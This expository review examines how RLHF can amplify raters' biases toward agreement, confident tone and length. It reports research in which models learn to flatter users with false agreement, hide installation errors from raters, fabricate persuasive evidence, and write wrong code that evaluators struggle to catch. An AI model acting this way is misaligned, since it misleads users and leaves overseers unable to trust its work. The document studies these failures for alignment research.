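Suppose a policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correction. At β = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(1), or 2.72. The ratio of agreement to correction rises from 30:70 to 81.5:70, so the policy now agrees 54% of the time. If corrections had earned 0.5 more instead, agreement would have fallen to 14%.

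The starting rate also matters. A policy that started out agreeing 2% of the time would reach about 5% under the same reward and pressure. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes when a model is sure of its own answer regardless of the user's opinion. This fits the case above in which the model always gets some questions right, because reweighting changes little unless the starting model's answers vary.

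When optimisation pressure is weak, the condition simplifies, and sycophancy increases if agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. Under stronger pressure, comparing the means can give the wrong prediction, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Agreement has a much higher mean. At β = 1 it becomes more common, with a weight of 2.7 against an average of 2.0 for corrections. At β = 2 the weights are 7.4 for agreement and 21 for corrections, so the policy moves towards correction. In the same way, a few sycophantic answers with very high scores could make sycophancy increase even when corrections have the higher mean.

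A developer can also use a reward model without further training through best-of-N, which means drawing N answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Shapira and colleagues show that, if there are no ties, best-of-N changes the average of g by exactly N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)). When N is large, U^(N−1) is close to zero for all but the top-scoring answers, so the change depends mainly on which behaviours are common among those answers.

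Even a small N has a large effect when raters use a simple cue. If the developer in the worked example draws four answers and keeps a confident one if there is one, approval reaches 98% and the false positive rate reaches 96%. The share of correct answers rises to 74%, provided that the same prompt yields both right and wrong answers.

### How a rater's bias enters the reward

The theorems so far take the reward as given. To find out where a preference for agreement comes from, Shapira and colleagues look at comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction, since only these mixed pairs show directly which kind of answer raters prefer. They average the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, log[p / (1 − p)], over all mixed pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, this average equals the mean reward gap.

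The reward gap of 0.5 in the example therefore corresponds to a fairly mild bias. A reward model would learn this gap from raters who chose the agreeing answer in 62% of mixed pairs. At β = 2, the gap is enough to raise the policy's agreement with a false belief from 30% to 54%.

Even if raters usually choose agreement in mixed pairs, where one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, the mean reward gap can favor correction, because log-odds become very large when one side almost always loses. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining 5% are so absurd that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters then choose agreement in 57% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds and the mean reward gap are both slightly negative. Firm rejection of blatant flattery can therefore offset a mild general preference for agreement, at least under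 weak pressure. If the choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, the guarantee holds only when the bias is large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors on mixed pairs.

This bias is a preference for whatever the user believes. Even ratings that are perfectly balanced between two political positions, for instance, can contain it, because agreeing with the user raises approval on both sides. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may like answers that seem supportive, or may share the user's misconception. Because of the second possibility, they conjecture, but do not test, that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Users who click a thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own prompts, while most paid annotators are not.

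### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how often existing reward models prefer answers that agree with the user. They used factual questions from a sycophancy benchmark in which the user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply. In one question, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

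The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, so the reward favoured correction on most prompts. The share favouring agreement was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first reply. Whether training would increase sycophancy overall also depends on the size of the score gaps and on how often the starting model agrees.

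The researchers next tested whether these gaps predict the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap, drew answers from a different language model without telling it to agree or correct, and applied best-of-N. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on the others. This result is partly built into the method, because the researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and select the answers. But the gap was measured on one model's scripted answers and still predicted the direction of change for another model's ordinary answers, which was not guaranteed. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

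The 30 to 40% figure is less certain than the sign test. The instructions changed the style of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding to an encouraging tone. Not every prompt contains a false belief. One printed example asks for a favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models were also small and public, whereas leading developers often use larger private ones.

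### What happens when the reward model is imperfect

The theorems about the reweighted policy and the origin of its reward describe an ideal form of RLHF. They assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them as well as its form allows, and training that reaches the exact optimum, none of which holds in practice.

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect proxy for human ratings. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. At first the proxy and gold scores both rose. Later the proxy score kept rising while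 the gold score fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

They describe the curves in terms of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the log ratio in the drift penalty. With a and b as constants that depend on the proxy, the gold score is approximately

d (a − b d) for best-of-N

d (a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak. A larger policy gained less from training but did not over-optimise more. Adding a drift penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier.

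They attributed the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which the policy produces kinds of answers that the proxy was not trained to score. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak for the adversarial form, and warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of it.

Later work found similar curves in methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues report in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the standard. Correcting for answer length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse. They also found that models with less capacity, or with a tighter limit on drift, extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. This matters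 for raters' heuristics because the cues that raters can use quickly also tend to be simple.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once the model's drift, K, exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further drift brings no real improvement and risks making answers worse. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore adds only about 0.7 to the drift a developer can safely allow. A test of this prediction used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in the best gold score,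 compared with 57% for M itself. Plain log M fit that proxy's data about equally well, and with either formula the returns from more comparisons diminish very quickly.

The pattern survived when added random noise changed a third of the labels. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate, but the influence of a cue that most raters share remains.

Because the gold model is correct by definition, the curves can show a gap between proxy reward and approval but not one between approval and correctness. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and mention labellers who choose answers that only appear to match what they want. In the worked example, the reward matched the rater's approval perfectly, and the false positive rate still rose to 83%. If a gold model accepted confident wrong answers as that rater does, its score would have risen throughout.

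The same applies to collecting fresh comparisons as training proceeds. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, dividing training into k rounds, with a new reward model each round, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. This assumes that the constants don't change between rounds and that the labels are correct. Fresh ratings from people with the same habits don't guarantee correct labels.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

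A rater can read all of a written answer, but when a model runs commands or searches the web, the rater may see only a log or a final message. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rater who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the option with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF then finds the policy whose results look best to the rater.

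Lang and colleagues divide the rater's mistakes into overestimation and underestimation. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

The worked example fits this equation if apparent value is approval and true value is correctness. Overestimation is then the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and underestimation is the share that are right but rejected. Before training, approval minus correctness (64 − 60) and overestimation minus underestimation (16 − 12) both equal 4. At β = 2, both differences are 21 (93 − 72 and 23 − 2).

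Their main theorem compares the policy that is truly best with the policy that looks best, when neither is best on both counts. Switching from the first to the second raises apparent value and lowers true value, so average overestimation must rise, average underestimation must fall, or both. They call the rise in overestimation deceptive inflation. They call the fall in underestimation overjustification, because the policy gives up some true value to make its good work visible. Neither requires intent by the model. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

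In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. If the log is empty, the rater doesn't know whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose, for illustration, that a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure −6 and a skipped installation 0. A rater who thinks an empty log hides a failure with probability h will value it at −6h. Hiding an error then looks better than showing it unless h is above 5/6, so only a very suspicious rater would remove the incentive to hide errors. In Lang and colleagues' own version, simulated agents switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly at the threshold the theory predicted.

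Suspicion also has drawbacks. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. A rater who takes an empty log as a sign that the agent did no work will train it to print long reports that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they have done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

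The rater goes wrong in these examples because their belief ignores how the policy behaves. Lang and colleagues show that a perfect reasoner who knew the policy exactly would make no error on average, though they consider such a rater unrealistic. In the worked example, this rater would know that 75% of confident answers are right and so would not treat them all as right, but still could not tell which ones were wrong.

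Lang and colleagues also tried giving the training algorithm an exact description of what the rater sees and believes. In three of four small test cases, this produced the best policy where standard RLHF had failed, although they attributed one success to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the algorithm cannot learn from any number of ratings how much the user objects to the suppression.

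### When a cue is costly to fake

Raters might do better to rely on cues that are hard to fake. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) study this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the Contestant can change their features at a cost before the Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth +1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so they will change their features only if this gets them accepted and costs less than 2.

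In their opening example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books nobody reads. Suppose the school wants families with more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 50 books. If it asks for 100, families with as few as 51 will buy their way in. If it asks for 150, only families that already had more than 100 will find it worth buying the rest. The rule is then as informative as if nobody had gamed it. But suitable families with fewer than 150 books must buy some they do not need, much as the suspicious rater's agent had to print unwanted reports.

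This works because faking the cue costs money and the school knows how much. If books were free, no threshold would help. Hardt and colleagues prove a general version for when raising each feature has a fixed price per unit. The Jury can do no better than to score people on the total price of their features and set a suitable threshold. Features that anyone can change for free drop out of the score. In tests on spam from a Brazilian social network, a classifier built on these principles beat a standard one even when spammers gamed the system only a little.

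With more complicated costs, Hardt and colleagues show that getting close to the best rule is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a locally optimal rule is PLS-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of local search problems with no known efficient solution.

In Hardt and colleagues' game, the Jury chooses its rule in anticipation of the Contestant's response, but a rater who learned from human speech to trust confidence has not anticipated how a policy will respond. The policy's response can also be more useful than the Contestant's. In the game, changing a feature never changes whether the person deserves acceptance, whereas in RLHF a policy may produce a cue by getting the answer right.

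The drift penalty is the closest thing in RLHF to a barrier against producing a cue, and the barrier is higher for cues the starting model rarely produces. A confident tone was easy to increase in the worked example because 40% of wrong answers already had it. Suppose the rater relied instead on a feature found in only one wrong answer in 1,000, such as a working link to a source that supports the claim. At β = 2, reweighting would raise the share of wrong answers with that feature to 0.7%, compared with 83% for the confident tone. At β = 10, the feature's share would reach 96%.

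## Experiments on the cues raters use and how they can be exploited

The theory took the rater's rule as given, but experiments on people can show which cues raters actually use and whether anyone who learns those cues can exploit them. They also bear on the dispute between ecological rationality and the older heuristics-and-biases tradition. A cue that works in ordinary human writing but fails in a model's output supports the ecological account of a rater's mistakes, while one that works in neither supports the older account.

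### Profiles selected to look human

The clearest demonstration is *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023). In six experiments, 4,600 people read short self-descriptions and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. In the three main experiments, half the descriptions came from real users' profiles on Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid or the freelance marketplace Guru. Versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, wrote the other half after further training on such profiles.

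Participants were right 50 to 52% of the time. Offering a bonus for accuracy in the dating experiment made no difference (51.6%), and neither did telling participants in the professional experiment after each answer whether it was right (51.2%).

But participants' answers agreed slightly more than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so they must have shared some cues. To identify these cues, Jakesch and colleagues fitted one regression to predict which profiles participants suspected were written by AI, and another to predict which ones actually were. An odds ratio above 1 means that profiles with the feature were more likely to be suspected, in the first regression, or to be AI-written, in the second.

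| Feature of the profile | Odds ratio for suspecting AI | Odds ratio for actual AI authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Words about family | 0.91 | 1.01 |

Participants were right to suspect repetition, but gave it too little weight. Grammar, long words and contractions misled them, and pronouns and family words had no detectable link to the real author. The profiles did contain usable cues. A separate group of 1,300 people had marked which profiles seemed nonsensical or repetitive, and a simple rule using only those marks identified the author correctly 58.8% of the time.

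Jakesch and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the participants' judgements. The better one correctly predicted 58.1% of judgements on new profiles. The researchers then generated many new profiles, kept the 20% that the classifiers rated most likely to pass as human, and showed a sample to new participants. Participants called these profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for ordinary AI profiles and 51.7% for profiles written by people. Participants with these rates would be right 43% of the time on an equal mix of selected and human-written profiles, which is worse than chance.

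A predictor that is right 58% of the time can be accurate enough to do this. Much of what it missed was disagreement among the participants. Their kappa was 0.07, so by a rough calculation, even someone who knew exactly what share of people would call each profile human could predict one person's answer only about 60% of the time. Selection also uses only the extreme forecasts. A well-calibrated forecaster who is right 58% of the time makes forecasts that are, on average, 8 percentage points away from 50%. If those forecasts follow a bell curve, the top fifth average 14 points above the overall average, which is almost exactly the rise that Jakesch and colleagues observed.

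The experiment isolates the effect of selection because the language models never adapted to the participants. Predicting people's judgements and discarding most of the output was enough to exploit the cues they used. However, the participants judged who wrote a profile, not whether it was correct, so the result does not show that selection would hide factual errors in the same way.

Neither account clearly fits all the cues. Trusting a warm sentence about family fits the ecological account, because such sentences reliably indicated a human author until models learned to write them too. The suspicion of long words is harder to defend, because it may rest on a stereotype about how machines write that was never valid anywhere. Few participants can have had much practice at spotting AI profiles, and Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people picked up their heuristics from the media and other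 social settings.

### A confident tone and the errors behind it

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much different kinds of error lower raters' judgments of quality. One group of paid annotators marked specific kinds of error in 900 product descriptions, how-to guides and summaries of news articles, most of them written by language models. Another group rated the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of what the request said lowered it much less.

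The annotators also found it hard to judge factual accuracy separately from other qualities. As a check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a text that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch made the text irrelevant but no less accurate. Annotators still marked more factual errors in it, perhaps because its irrelevance gave them a bad impression that affected how they judged its facts.

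In the main experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write authoritatively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language, which produced 1,500 texts. The researchers checked 300 of them themselves to estimate the true error rates. Annotators missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones.

Annotators found more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without any instruction about tone, but the researchers found fewer. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also found fewer factual errors in complex texts, but the annotators' estimates barely changed with complexity. The annotators were therefore misled by cautious tone and made little use of complexity, which would have helped them. The researchers' labels are an imperfect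 standard, since they knew what they were looking for and may also respond to tone.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality rating, though this may be because people perceive good answers as more assertive, rather than because a confident tone raises ratings. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary because the two models differ in other ways.

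A confident tone is plausibly a valid cue in ordinary human writing, since people who sound sure usually have some reason to be and are embarrassed when they turn out to be wrong. In this experiment, an instruction set the tone regardless of what information the model had, which should make the cue unreliable. The ecological account fits well, but Hosking and colleagues measured only half of it, because they had no human-written texts that varied in assertiveness. They also cite Lev-Ari and Keysar's finding that listeners consider non-native speakers less credible. An accent is poor evidence of a statement's truth in any environment, so at least some judgements based on manner of speaking are biases in the older sense.

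### Length and formatting

There is less direct evidence about length. Participants in the profile experiments were more likely to call longer profiles human, although length had no clear link to whether a human wrote them. Hosking and colleagues also cite a study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answer to a human one 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to a wordy, chatty style, of which length is only one part.

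Most of the evidence comes from reward models. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted the scores that a reward model trained on human comparisons gave to 4,000 answers, and found that they correlated strongly with answer length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds smaller features, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

Length was probably a fairly good cue when people did all the writing, because someone with nothing to say would struggle to fill a page. A language model can fill a page easily, so the length of its answer is a much weaker cue, though still a useful one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two methods that weakened the link between reward and length. Both also made the reward model worse at predicting people's preferences, and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators favoured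 the longer answer. A developer who treats every preference for length as a mistake will therefore remove some good judgement too. By contrast, it is hard to think of any body of writing in which exclamation marks indicate accuracy.

### Agreement in the rating data

Raters' preference for agreement shows up in the comparisons that developers use for training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a regression to predict which answer the crowdworker had chosen. The regression was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

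Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features of whether an answer was chosen, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. The bias is therefore mild, but the theorems on optimisation show how training can amplify a mild bias.

Sharma and colleagues also tested people on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, chose between an answer that explained why the belief was wrong and one that supported it persuasively. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The test was demanding because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each false answer from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers did not hold the mistaken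 beliefs themselves, so a preference for hearing their own views cannot explain their errors.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a much larger re-examination, weakens the simple claim that raters reward flattery. It used a language model to grade how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim, and whether that claim was valid. It covered HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions; and Community Alignment, which gathers choices from annotators in five countries. The figures below give, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

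| Collection | All pairs | User makes a valid factual claim | User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, raters favoured agreement with valid factual claims more than they favoured agreement overall. This is desirable because a good answer agrees with a user who is right. The worrying figure is the 23.4 for agreement with invalid claims in Chatbot Arena, where people rated replies to their own claims. It fits the conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. But the collections differ in many other respects. HH-RLHF also shows only a small preference for agreement with invalid claims, although its crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written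 the requests.

Agreement is a valid cue in ordinary life when a person's beliefs are usually right and the adviser forms an independent opinion. Suppose you are right about 70% of the yes-or-no questions you ask, and a friend who makes up their own mind is right about 80%. When the friend agrees with you, the chance that you are right rises to about 90%. If the friend would have agreed whatever you said, it stays at 70%. A sycophantic model resembles the friend who always agrees, and you can't tell from a single reply whether a model would have agreed with you regardless. Agreement is therefore a good candidate for a cue that works among people but loses its value in a model's output.

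### How people rate an AI that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, that put people in the position of the user. In two, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where readers judge who is at fault, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI set up to do one or the other.

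Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted the endorsing AI more. After the live conversations, they were also 13% more inclined to return to it. People who had received endorsement in these conversations rated themselves 25% more in the right, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, than people who had received criticism.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written a reply and others that a person had, although the replies were identical. Participants rated the replies more highly when they thought a person had written them, but endorsement shifted their view of themselves just as much in both groups. People seem to treat an AI's endorsement much as they would a person's.

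Across everyday requests for advice and other prompts, 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 forum posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. Someone who gives an AI's approval as much weight as a stranger's will therefore be misled. This is some of the best evidence for the ecological account, because it compares the same cue in human and machine replies. However, its standard of correctness is one online community's verdict, not an established fact.

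In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) collected valid responses from 1,003 people who read about conflicts at work or in private life, followed by AI replies at five levels from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence were higher for neutral or mildly supportive replies than for critical ones, but fell as the replies became flattering. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so their result could partly reflect a dislike of criticism. If a developer trained a model on ratings like Yu and Rau's, the highest reward would go to support too mild to look like flattery, which would give users less warning than open flattery does.

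Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that were given different instructions. An "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were mildly or strongly sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version gave a correct final answer to 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. All four scored about the same on ordinary questions without pressure.

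In a separate study, 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. On average, they rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic version 4.47. The objective version also scored lower on satisfaction than every other version. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the uninstructed one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time.

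Naveed and Fain caution that participants did not see the questions used to measure accuracy, so they never chose a wrong answer over a right one. The objective version may also have seemed cold, because its instructions changed both its tone and its willingness to disagree. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately and found that a warm or machine-like style made no significant difference to how much endorsement changed people's view of their own behaviour. Tone could still account for much of the gap in respect.

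### Raters who miss a swapped preference

All these studies assume that a rater's choice reflects some preference, but psychologists have long had reason to doubt how firmly people hold such preferences. In experiments on "choice blindness", Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces and then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had turned down.

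*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated this with the kind of task that RLHF uses. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. Four times for each person, the page that asked for an explanation showed the rejected answer as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had picked a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

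The experiment shows that a rater's explanation is weak evidence of what drove the choice. Researchers learn more about cues by varying them, as Hosking and colleagues did, than by asking raters for their reasons. The result is easy to over-read, however. Some participants may have forgotten the wording, because the page showed one unfamiliar text without the other beside it. In normal rating work, nobody swaps the answers, so the original choice goes into the data.

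Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after flipping a growing share of the labels at random. As the share rose from zero to half, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Once half the labels are flipped, the labels carry no information about raters' preferences, so the reward model cannot have learned to favor length from the raters. Some of the length bias in reward models may therefore come from how they learn from noisy ratings.

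### Which cues reach the reward

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five public reward models, including one at the top of a leading benchmark. The models' developers had used different data and had tried to remove some known biases, so a bias that remains is not necessarily one that raters hold. Even so, a policy trained with these models would be rewarded for producing the cues they score highly.

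To test for a length bias, Fein and colleagues had reward models choose between a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a correct one, which was either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. The oldest model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models were instead more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

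The preference for confidence persists in all five reward models. Each scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. When only the correct answer began with such an admission, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a policy on these scores would reward it for dropping hedges, whether or not its answers were right.

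All five also responded to the order in which options appeared, with differences of 2 to 28% between positions. The order of options is never evidence of which one is true, so this is the clearest case of a plain bias. People show a similar bias. Wu recalls an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and did not mention position as a reason.

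To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion, then added a suggestion from the user. The oldest model favoured wrong suggestions 63% of the time and right ones 60%, so its agreement was no useful guide to whether the user was right. The best newer model favoured wrong suggestions 24% of the time and right ones 96%. Another newer model favoured nearly all the right suggestions, but also 58% of the wrong ones.

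Fein and colleagues reduced the reward models' biases for length, confidence and order by finding a single direction in a model's internal representation that tracked each feature, and removing it. The method failed for agreement with users, because it could not make the models reject more of the users' wrong suggestions without side effects such as rejecting more of the right ones.

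## Experiments that train models on approval and measure correctness

The experiments on raters and reward models identify cues that earn approval, but they don't show whether training a model to earn approval leads people to accept more wrong answers. To find out, researchers have to measure approval and correctness on the same model before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did so in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the best-known and most disputed experiment on the subject.

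### Approval before and after RLHF

The reading questions came from QuALITY, whose passages average 5,000 tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), or about 15 minutes of reading. For each question, the model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had decided which answer was right. The programming problems came from APPS, where a program counts as correct only if it passes all of a problem's tests, 34 on average.

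Wen and colleagues used three training rewards. For reading, they trained one reward model on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, and a general one on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that evaluators usually judged a program by running two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers based the reward on this heuristic and gave it to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49).

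The policies were small models with about 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers on the reading task, and gave them three minutes per question with the passage on screen. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

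| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, where guessing would have made them wrong 50% of the time. Roughly half the answers were wrong, so the extra false positives alone should have raised approval by about 12 points.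 Approval rose by only 6, probably because the evaluators had also become more likely to reject right answers.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. Evaluators spent the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, though the statistical evidence is weaker for the programming task because it had only ten evaluators.

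Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, as a control. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the three imperfect rewards. How much reinforcement learning makes wrong answers persuasive therefore depends on what it rewards.

### How wrong answers got past the evaluators

Before RLHF, many of the model's arguments for wrong answers had obvious flaws. Some started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other, or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and their evidence looked more relevant. The model made up evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the trained model's fabrications more convincing. In an example about open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with fabricated quotations full of figures on the British and Australian economies,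 and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

Evaluators of programs often started by looking for code that would crash on unusual input, for instance by reading past the end of a list. The trained model wrote less code of this kind. Its programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and because they were hard to follow, evaluators relied more on running tests. Some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator had written, although the model had never seen those tests in training. In one case, an evaluator caught the error in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but missed the error in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

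These shortcuts are sensible. A muddled argument or a crash on simple input is a sign of error, and an evaluator with ten minutes can do little more than try a few simple cases. But training removed these signs from many wrong answers without correcting the answers, so the signs became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations, and it did no better than people at spotting the difference. The detector had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it performed little better than chance on programs from their own RLHF model.

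### A rerun with the story restored

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which challenged the earlier paper's experiment. They had meant to build on it, and at first they reproduced its pattern, with the reward model's score rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The original team's published model already chose B 88.5% of the time before any reinforcement learning.

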